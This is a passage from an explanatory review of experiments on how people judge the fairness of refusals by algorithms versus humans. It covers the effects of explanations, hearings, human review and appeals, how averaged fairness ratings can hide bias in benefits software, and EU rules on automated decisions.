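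Fairness scores also depended less on the result under the rule-based AI. With a human manager, workers rated above their self-assessment gave fairness scores 1.30 higher than workers rated below it. With the rule-based AI, the difference was 0.61. Garvey and colleagues found a similarly muted reaction among consumers, which they attributed to people seeing no intentions behind an AI's offer. That explanation may also apply to an AI's ratings.

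However, the 0.61 is based on few cases. The rule-based AI rated 88% of attempts as intermediate and only 1% as advanced, so almost the only workers it could rate above their self-assessment were the few who called themselves beginners. The gap between workers whose rating matched their self-assessment and those whose rating was lower is more reliable, and it also shrank under the AI, from 0.72 to 0.31.

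The workers also did not know that they were underpaid compared with people who had a human manager. They could not talk to one another, and the human managers were generous, rating 46% of attempts as advanced when workers gave themselves that rating only 31% of the time, so the rule-based AI's ratings may have seemed reasonable. In an ordinary workplace, colleagues would soon compare their pay, and those who found they earned less would have a reason to complain, whoever set the wage.

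Workers knew that both managers were AIs, yet considered one as fair as a human and the other less fair, so the AI label tested in the label experiments cannot alone explain the difference. The second manager paid less, but it may also have judged their work in ways that made less sense to them, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Refusals that matter

The worst outcomes in these experiments were an unwanted topic, a lost bonus of $1.30, a smaller share of earnings that averaged about nine euros, and ten minutes in a video game for no pay. The experiments show that people's reactions hold when they receive an actual decision, but nobody lost a job, a home or a disability benefit, and the stakes were often lower than the ones people imagined in vignettes.

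People may react differently to severe refusals. In the layoff research Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed, people who thought the employer's procedures unfair reacted worse the more severe the consequences were. Perhaps few students cared enough about a topic to ask who had allocated it, whereas someone who has lost her income may care a great deal who made the decision. People who imagined being employees in Choi and Chao's study thought better of an AI after a dismissal but not after a suspension, so the size of a loss might even reverse the comparison between AI and human decision-makers.

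Esch and colleagues suggest using vignettes to study very unfavourable outcomes. Vignettes are ethical and cheap, but they rely on people's predictions of their own feelings, which are probably least reliable for events they have never experienced. Chugunova and Luhan cite an experimental test of algorithmic dismissals, but people dismissed from an experiment lose some money and time, not their livelihood.

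Researchers cannot dismiss people at random, but they can vary what people learn about a refusal that would have happened anyway. J-PAL's summary *Reducing Perceptions of Discrimination* describes a study of 4,000 online workers who had not been promoted. Depending on their group, they believed that the decision-maker was a manager who knew their demographic characteristics, a manager who didn't, or an algorithm. Ruebeck's *Reducing perceptions of discrimination* (2025) lists effort, performance and whether workers stay among the outcomes, so the study measures behaviour as well as opinions. Because all the workers compared were refused promotion, the study can test whether the decision-maker matters after a real refusal, but not whether it matters more after a refusal than after a promotion.

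A benefits office that plans to automate its decisions could introduce the software in different branches in a random order. Researchers could then compare claimants refused by a caseworker with those refused by the software, without misleading anyone about who decided or withholding money for the sake of the study. They would have to check that the caseworkers and the software had refused similar people, since a difference in who was refused would alter the ratings even if claimants didn't care who decided.

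## Can explanation, voice or human review make up for a bad outcome?

A benefits office can't grant every claim, but it can choose how it refuses people. It can explain its reasons, hear claimants before it decides, or have a caseworker review what the software proposes. Martin and Waldman (2022) write in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* that European data protection law requires similar safeguards when firms leave significant decisions entirely to software, and that these might include rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

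People may like explanation, voice or human review even when these remedies don't make up for a bad outcome. Ratings collected before people know the result show only how a procedure looks in advance. Ratings of refusals alone can show which kinds of refusal seem fairer, but measuring how much of the damage a remedy repairs also requires ratings of good outcomes to compare with.

### Explaining the decision

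Leventhal's six criteria don't include explanation, which Colquitt's scale classes as informational justice. But applicants who don't know how a bank made its decision can't tell whether the process was accurate, consistent or free of bias. An explanation therefore supports those criteria indirectly by helping applicants check them, and it can also reveal that the bank failed to meet them.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues ran three experiments on algorithmic decisions, varying the scenario and the style of explanation but not the outcome. Style mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the scenarios hid any effect of style. A refused applicant normally gets one letter, so its style may matter little to her. Participants commented on arbitrariness, indignity and being judged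 by generalisations, which a better-worded letter might not fix. In *Explaining Models* (2019), an experiment with more than 160 Mechanical Turk workers, some kinds of explanation seemed inherently less fair and others increased confidence in the algorithm, but reactions also depended on people's existing views about algorithms.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied people who had a real reason to be disappointed. The idea came from a university class where some teaching assistants had marked homework more harshly than others. The instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically to make them fair, which reassured the students, but they were upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades.

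In the experiment, 103 people taking an online course wrote an essay and graded it themselves. They then received a grade that an algorithm had calculated from the grades their classmates gave the essay. With low transparency, learners read only that the grade came from their peers. With medium transparency, they also read that the algorithm had adjusted for graders' bias and accuracy. With high transparency, they saw each classmate's grade and the adjustments as well. Learners then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Those whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves counted as disappointed.

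| Transparency | Disappointed learners | Other learners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

The explanation in the medium version addresses bias suppression and accuracy, and the trust gap between disappointed and satisfied learners disappeared in that version. This was partly because satisfied learners trusted the system 0.48 points less, while disappointed learners trusted it 0.70 points more. The reported statistics imply that each version had roughly 15 to 20 disappointed learners, so the standard error of the 0.70-point gain is about 0.4 and the true gain could be close to zero. The trust score also included a question about how well learners understood the grading, and an explanation could raise that rating without making anyone think the process was fairer.

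Kizilcec offers two reasons why the extra detail hurt. It may have confused people, since learners in the high version reported understanding less than those in the medium one, or drawn their attention back to the disappointing grade. It could also have given them something specific to resent, such as one classmate's unusually low mark.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested explanations with a much larger sample of 4,250 Germans. Everyone read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student who applied for a master's degree. The authorities refused all three. In some versions an official signed the refusal letters, and in others the letters stated that the decision was fully automated.

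The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some contained only the refusal, and some added only that it followed "the applicable regulations". Others gave the general rule, and two versions also applied it to the case. The causal explanation was that the student had earned 8 credit points in biological psychology, fewer than the rules required. The counterfactual explanation was that she would have got in with 10 points. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The table gives the average of the two ratings.

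| Reasons in the letter | Official decided | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| General rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.22 |
| Rule and cause | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Two figures in the table differ from those in the paper's appendix. The appendix gives the automated letters 3.87 with a counterfactual and 3.76 with a cause, but Henning and Langenbach's text and regressions imply that these two figures should be swapped.

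Giving reasons about the individual case raised ratings of automated refusals by more than a point and ratings of officials' refusals by about 0.8, which cut the gap between officials and software by more than half. German law exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, although reasons helped automated decisions most.

The causal explanation raised ratings of the decision by 0.94 and ratings of the treatment by 1.09. It therefore seems to have worked partly by persuading readers that the refusal was right, so an authority with a poor reason, or none, could not expect the same benefit. Even the highest-rated letters scored only about 4, the midpoint of the scale. Nobody read about a successful application, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations offset the effect of a refusal on ratings. The participants were also judging other people's refusals.

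Esch and colleagues explained how the AI worked, which made no difference to ratings, whereas the most effective letters here explained why people had lost. This may account for the different results, though nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation in one experiment.

### Voice and control over the result

Voice helps make a procedure representative, and outcome control helps make its decisions correctable. People accept an unfavourable decision from a human authority more readily after a hearing. Henning and Langenbach cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which the right to a hearing also made automated legal decisions seem fairer.

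Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested outcome control with real goods. In the study, 71 people in 23 groups shared snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they took home. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and an algorithm from the website Spliddit chose the division.

The algorithm chooses the division that gives the largest number when everyone's points are multiplied together. Suppose one division gives two people 500 points' worth each, and another gives them 800 and 400. The products are 250,000 and 320,000, so the algorithm chooses the second, although the first is more equal. One participant objected to this rule only after seeing its result.

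Participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7 at three points: when they first saw it, after the researchers had explained the algorithm and shown everyone's points, and after the group had discussed the result and had a chance to change it. The table shows participants' ratings of their own shares. The last row is a weighted average of the other two.

| First rating of own share | First result | After explanation | After chance to change it |
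|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or lower (27 people) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| 6 or 7 (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Everyone | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |

Explanation tended to raise satisfaction among people who had been less satisfied and lower it among those who had been more satisfied. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since people whose first rating was unusually low or high by chance would tend to move back towards the average anyway. But the interviews suggest that explanation also had real effects in both directions. One woman had wondered whether her partner gave her so many items because of her sex, and was reassured to see that he had wanted only a few. Others became less happy when they saw that the points were unevenly spread.

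Lee and colleagues also report that explaining the algorithm's rules did not by itself make results seem fairer. They base this on interviews, because they collected no ratings between explaining the rules and showing the points.

The chance to change the result raised ratings in both groups, which regression to the mean can't explain. Only about five of the 23 groups used it. Several participants tried other divisions, found none better and accepted the original. Talking also helped. One person gave up an item after learning that another wanted it for a flight. But some people found it hard to complain when their own points suggested that they had done well.

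The design can't separate the effects of control, discussion and time, because every group went through the same steps in the same order. For groups that changed the division, control also removed part of the bad outcome instead of making up for it. The plumber has less room to bargain, since she can't redistribute the bank's money and the bank can't sensibly let her approve her own loan.

### Human review

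A human reviewer could improve accuracy by noticing what the software missed, and correctability by overruling it. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk about police deployment, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure and the accuracy of its predictions from 1 to 7.

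| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official who analyses every case and also sees the algorithm's assessment | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The combination with high human involvement scored best. Perceived accuracy explained much of its advantage over an official alone, but not why people disliked leaving everything to the algorithm. An official who mostly follows the algorithm added only 0.20 points, which roughly fits Newman and colleagues' prediction that people would care about a reviewer's real influence. In four studies of hiring, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues likewise found that people acting as applicants rated algorithm-driven recruitment as less fair than recruitment by a human, with or without an algorithm's help.

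Hermstrüwer and Langenbach didn't tell participants the outcome of any decision, such as whether the police had searched their street or a school had turned down their child. The 0.56-point difference between the best- and worst-rated procedures therefore reflects how people judge human review before they know the outcome, not whether it helps them accept a bad one.

### The right to appeal

Martin and Waldman varied outcomes and safeguards together. In nine surveys on Mechanical Turk, people read short descriptions of algorithmic decisions about advertisements, song suggestions, online videos, hiring and insurance claims. They rated their agreement that each decision was legitimate on a slider scored from −100 to 100. The safeguards included notice that a computer had made the decision, an impact assessment, an annual audit, a professional who oversaw the system, and an appeal to a review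 board.

| | No safeguard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.23 | 35.83 |
| Bad outcome | −4.07 | 17.89 |
| Gap | 37.30 | 17.94 |

An appeal closed about half of the gap in ratings between good and bad outcomes, almost entirely by raising ratings of bad ones. Brockner and Wiesenfeld described this outcome-by-process interaction, but the experiments with a single algorithm did not find it. The two columns in the table come from different surveys, however. In the last survey, which varied outcomes and safeguards together, an appeal added 8.33 points more than notice did, averaged over good and bad outcomes. If almost all of that gain came from bad outcomes, ratings of those would have risen by about 17 points, close to the 22 in the table.

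The other safeguards in the same survey made little difference compared with notice. An audit scored about 3 points higher, human oversight about the same, and an impact assessment nearly 5 points lower. Martin and Waldman's professional oversees the automated system, whereas the official in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment analyses every case, so the two results on human involvement only seem to contradict each other.

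An appeal did not make up for a decision that people thought rested on a bad reason. When the program had partly used race, bad outcomes scored −43.59 without an appeal and −33.17 with one. Good outcomes scored −34.18, far below bad outcomes from a program that had not used race. A fair hearing afterwards apparently does not fix a procedure that fails the criteria of bias suppression and ethicality from the start.

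The bad outcomes in this study ranged from an unpaid insurance claim to a playlist of unwelcome songs. The effect of an appeal is averaged across all of them, so it may not hold for the most serious refusals. Participants were also onlookers who each rated 20 to 30 descriptions. Seeing so many versions may have made the safeguards more noticeable, much as explanation styles mattered more to participants in Binns and colleagues' study when they saw several.

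### Which remedies have helped people who lost?

The evidence is strongest for giving specific reasons, because Henning and Langenbach assigned them at random and every applicant had received an unfavourable decision. Kizilcec's learners had also had a bad outcome themselves, and a short account of the procedure seems to have restored some of their trust, but there were few of them. Lee and colleagues' dissatisfied participants became more accepting after a chance to change the division, but the study had no comparison group, so something else might have changed their minds.

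The right to appeal made bad outcomes more acceptable to onlookers, but they read only that an appeal was possible, not that a review board had upheld the refusal. A claimant who appeals and loses has been refused twice, and may conclude that the appeal was for show. Most real appeals presumably fail, so an organisation would most need to know how people react when they do.

The evidence so far mainly shows that people view human review of every case favourably before they know the outcome. Such review may well help refused claimants too, particularly if the reviewer can reverse the software's decision and sometimes does, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment gives no evidence either way.

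## Do fairness ratings show whether a system is fair?

A benefits office can raise its fairness ratings by explaining refusals better, even if its decisions stay the same. Its ratings can also stay high while its software treats some people badly. Claimants whom biased software favours have little reason to doubt it, and those it refuses may accept the result because they assume that a machine is impartial.

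### An average that hides the bias

Suppose the office's software decides 1,000 claims, 800 from people in group A and 200 from people in group B, and that 60% of each group are entitled to the benefit. The software refuses everyone who isn't entitled, but it also refuses 5% of the entitled claimants in group A and 30% of those in group B. The office then asks all the claimants to rate how fair the process was on a scale from 1 to 7. Claimants know only their own result, so in both groups successful claimants give an average rating of 5.5 and refused claimants 3.5.

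| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Entitled to the benefit | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrongly refused | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Successful | 456 | 84 | 540 |
| Refused, rightly or wrongly | 344 | 116 | 460 |
| Average rating | 4.64 | 4.34 | 4.58 |

If the software had wrongly refused only 5% of entitled claimants in group B as well, the overall average would have been 4.64. The bias lowers it by just 0.06 points, which is the product of group B's share of claimants (0.2), the share of group B who are entitled (0.6), the extra rate of wrong refusals (0.25) and the difference a refusal makes to a rating (2 points). The same bias would lower the average even less if group B were smaller.

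The two groups' average ratings differ by 0.30 points, but the office may not learn much from this. If only a fifth of claimants reply and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.27, so it could easily be due to chance. The same difference would appear without any bias if only 44% of group B were entitled.

Trust in machines can make the survey even more misleading. Suppose caseworkers used to decide the claims, wrongly refused 5% of entitled claimants in both groups, and received an average fairness rating of 4.64. Suppose also that refused claimants rate the software 0.6 points higher than they would a caseworker, roughly the AI's advantage after bad news in Choi and Chao's first two experiments. The biased software then averages 4.86 overall. Even group B rates it 4.69, slightly higher than it rated the caseworkers, although the software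 wrongly refuses six times as many of the group's entitled claimants as they did. Other studies have found that refused people rate algorithms lower than humans, which could make the software look worse than it is.

Workers in Wang and colleagues' study rated an algorithm as less fair when its error rates were unequal, but the researchers had shown them those rates, and claimants rarely see such figures.

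### Less outrage at an algorithm

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021) that people who assume algorithms are fair are less likely to recognise racial or gender disparities in an algorithm's decisions than in a human's.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight main experiments on this question. In most of them, participants read about a software company that hired almost no women, although many applied. Either a human-resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm had rated the applications and systematically given women fewer stars than men. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for four of the experiments.

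| What participants rated | People | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How prejudiced its motives were | 230 | 72.43 | 54.04 |
| How objective it was | 230 | 25.45 | 51.04 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 770 | 73.40 | 61.10 |
| Outrage at the company | 458 | 60.15 | 64.50 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 225 | 66.58 | 49.08 |

Bigman and colleagues argue that people's outrage depends on why someone discriminated as well as on the result. People think an algorithm lacks a full mind, so they find it harder to believe that it dislikes women.

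To test this, the researchers told some participants who had built the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 when the programmers' company was known as hostile to women and 4.96 when it was known for treating them equally. The algorithm treated women identically in both versions, so the 0.87-point difference came entirely from what participants believed about the programmers. When a human discriminated, outrage averaged 5.85.

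Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Participants saw more prejudice in an algorithm when the researchers described it as humanlike (59.79 against 46.42 out of 100), but they were no more outraged (51.83 against 52.12). The researchers suggest that people are also more forgiving of humanlike machines, which may be true, but they had predicted more outrage.

The difference in outrage at the discrimination is well supported. Five further experiments found it for race, age and gender, with sizes from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in the United Kingdom. Among technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference, so ignorance of AI does not seem to be the cause. However, some of this work dates from 2019 or earlier, and people may now attribute motives to AI more readily.

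Being less outraged at an algorithm than at a person isn't necessarily a mistake, and Bigman and colleagues do not call it one. Participants in the liability experiment read that the law required discriminatory intent. Someone who thinks an algorithm cannot intend anything should then find the company less liable for an algorithm's decision, even though the women lost their chance of a job either way.

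Participants' outrage at the company is a reason not to exaggerate the danger. Before they learned of the discrimination, they were angrier at the company that used an algorithm (23.58) than at the one that used a human (11.42). The news raised their anger by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the human, which left no significant difference between the two. They also rated the hiring process as about equally unfair, at 17.89 with the algorithm and 20.32 with the human. A survey would therefore probably register discrimination by an algorithm if everyone knew about it, but an audit often has to find it first.

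### Who suspects discrimination

None of the participants in these experiments was a victim of the discrimination. In the British sample, women's outrage fell less than men's when an algorithm rather than a person discriminated by gender, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 Americans in August 2022 to think of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system and got different results. In one, a bank's website charged one of them a higher interest rate. Half of the participants always got the worse result, and for the other half the friend always did. The scenarios didn't mention race, so participants had to decide for themselves whether race was the reason. The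 table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's regressions.

| | People of colour: friend did worse | People of colour: they did worse | White people: friend did worse | White people: they did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fair the outcome was | 3.31 | 2.83 | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| Trust in the system | 2.89 | 2.49 | 2.57 | 2.84 |
| How questionable the outcome was | 4.89 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 4.69 |
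| How likely it was in everyday life | 3.96 | 4.07 | 4.32 | 3.50 |

People of colour rated a decision as less fair when it disadvantaged them. White participants rated decisions about equally fair whether or not they were disadvantaged (p = 0.645). Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the two groups showed opposite patterns, which is true for trust but not for fairness.

White participants trusted the system more when they lost than when their friend did, the opposite of what self-interest would lead us to expect. They also thought they were less likely to lose in real life. Presumably they saw their own bad result as a quirk and their friend's as discrimination. Participants therefore rated the same disparity differently depending on who it hurt, partly because they drew on what they knew about the world.

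The scenarios also suggest where people find bias hardest to spot. Participants gave their lowest fairness ratings to differences in interest rates, insurance premiums and the salaries of recommended jobs. One of the three highest ratings was for an automated interview in which two friends did equally well but only one got the job. Kim and colleagues attribute low ratings to economic harm, but losing a job offer is surely an economic harm too. Perhaps participants could more easily think of an innocent reason for the interview result, since only one person could get the job.

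The study has no human decision-maker for comparison. Its question about how fair the outcome was "for you" is also ambiguous when the friend did worse, since some people may have rated how good the outcome was for themselves.

### What ratings can still tell an organisation

An organisation has good reasons to care about perceived fairness even when it doesn't reliably reflect actual fairness. MacCoun reports that litigants who thought their arbitration was fair were more likely to accept the award. Bigman and colleagues cite research in which people who got a job through an unfair selection process were less committed to their employer and more likely to leave, so an unfair process can harm an organisation even when the people affected get a good outcome. Some people entitled to benefits may never apply if they think the benefits software is rigged, however accurate it is.

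But these effects also make undeserved trust dangerous. Claimants who are wrongly refused have less reason to appeal if they think the software is impartial, so the office is less likely to discover its mistakes.

The people affected may also notice faults that don't appear in error rates. An auditor can only count errors against some standard of the right decision, and that standard may be biased. Bigman and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that marks women down because more of them leave the company. If women do leave more often, an auditor who checks the algorithm's predictions against staff records will find them accurate. But the women who left could explain that they did so because of a sexist workplace or a lack of promotions. Error rates also don't show whether claimants could correct a mistake in their file, or whether anyone treated them with respect.

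### Audits and complaint records

An audit can reveal bias that individual applicants can't see. Amazon developed a program that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", though the company said it never used the program. A woman it rejected would not have known why unless she could compare her score with those of similar men.

The benefits office could ask experienced caseworkers to reassess a random sample of refused claims without telling them which group each claimant belonged to. In the example above, 36 of the 116 refusals in group B were wrong, or 31%, compared with 24 of the 344 in group A, or 7%. With 50 refusals from each group, the caseworkers would find about 16 errors in group B and 3 or 4 in group A. This difference in error rates is much clearer evidence of unfairness than a gap of 0.30 points in a survey, and a difference in how many people in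 each group are entitled to benefits can't explain it.

To do this, the office has to know which group each person belongs to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require organisations to look for bias if they merely use an AI system.

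Complaint records are useful mainly for their details. If several claimants report that the software counted the same payment twice, for example, the office can look for that fault. The number of complaints is less informative. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants complains, the office will receive about four justified complaints from group B and two from group A, too few to reveal the difference in error rates. People who trust the software may not complain at all. It is unclear whether reminding them that algorithms can be biased would change this, because the effect of such a reminder was uncertain in Choi and Chao's experiment. The office therefore also needs to check refusals that nobody has challenged.

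### Process rights in EU law

EU law gives people some rights over how an organisation makes decisions about them, even when those decisions are correct. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a law authorises them, a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

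This rule applies now but may change. Member states agreed on their position on amending the GDPR in October 2026 but still had to negotiate the final text, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

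The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the European Union postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The right to an explanation is therefore formally in force, but it is unclear how many people can rely on it yet. Refused claimants may have to depend on Article 22, which does not help them if a caseworker made the final decision.
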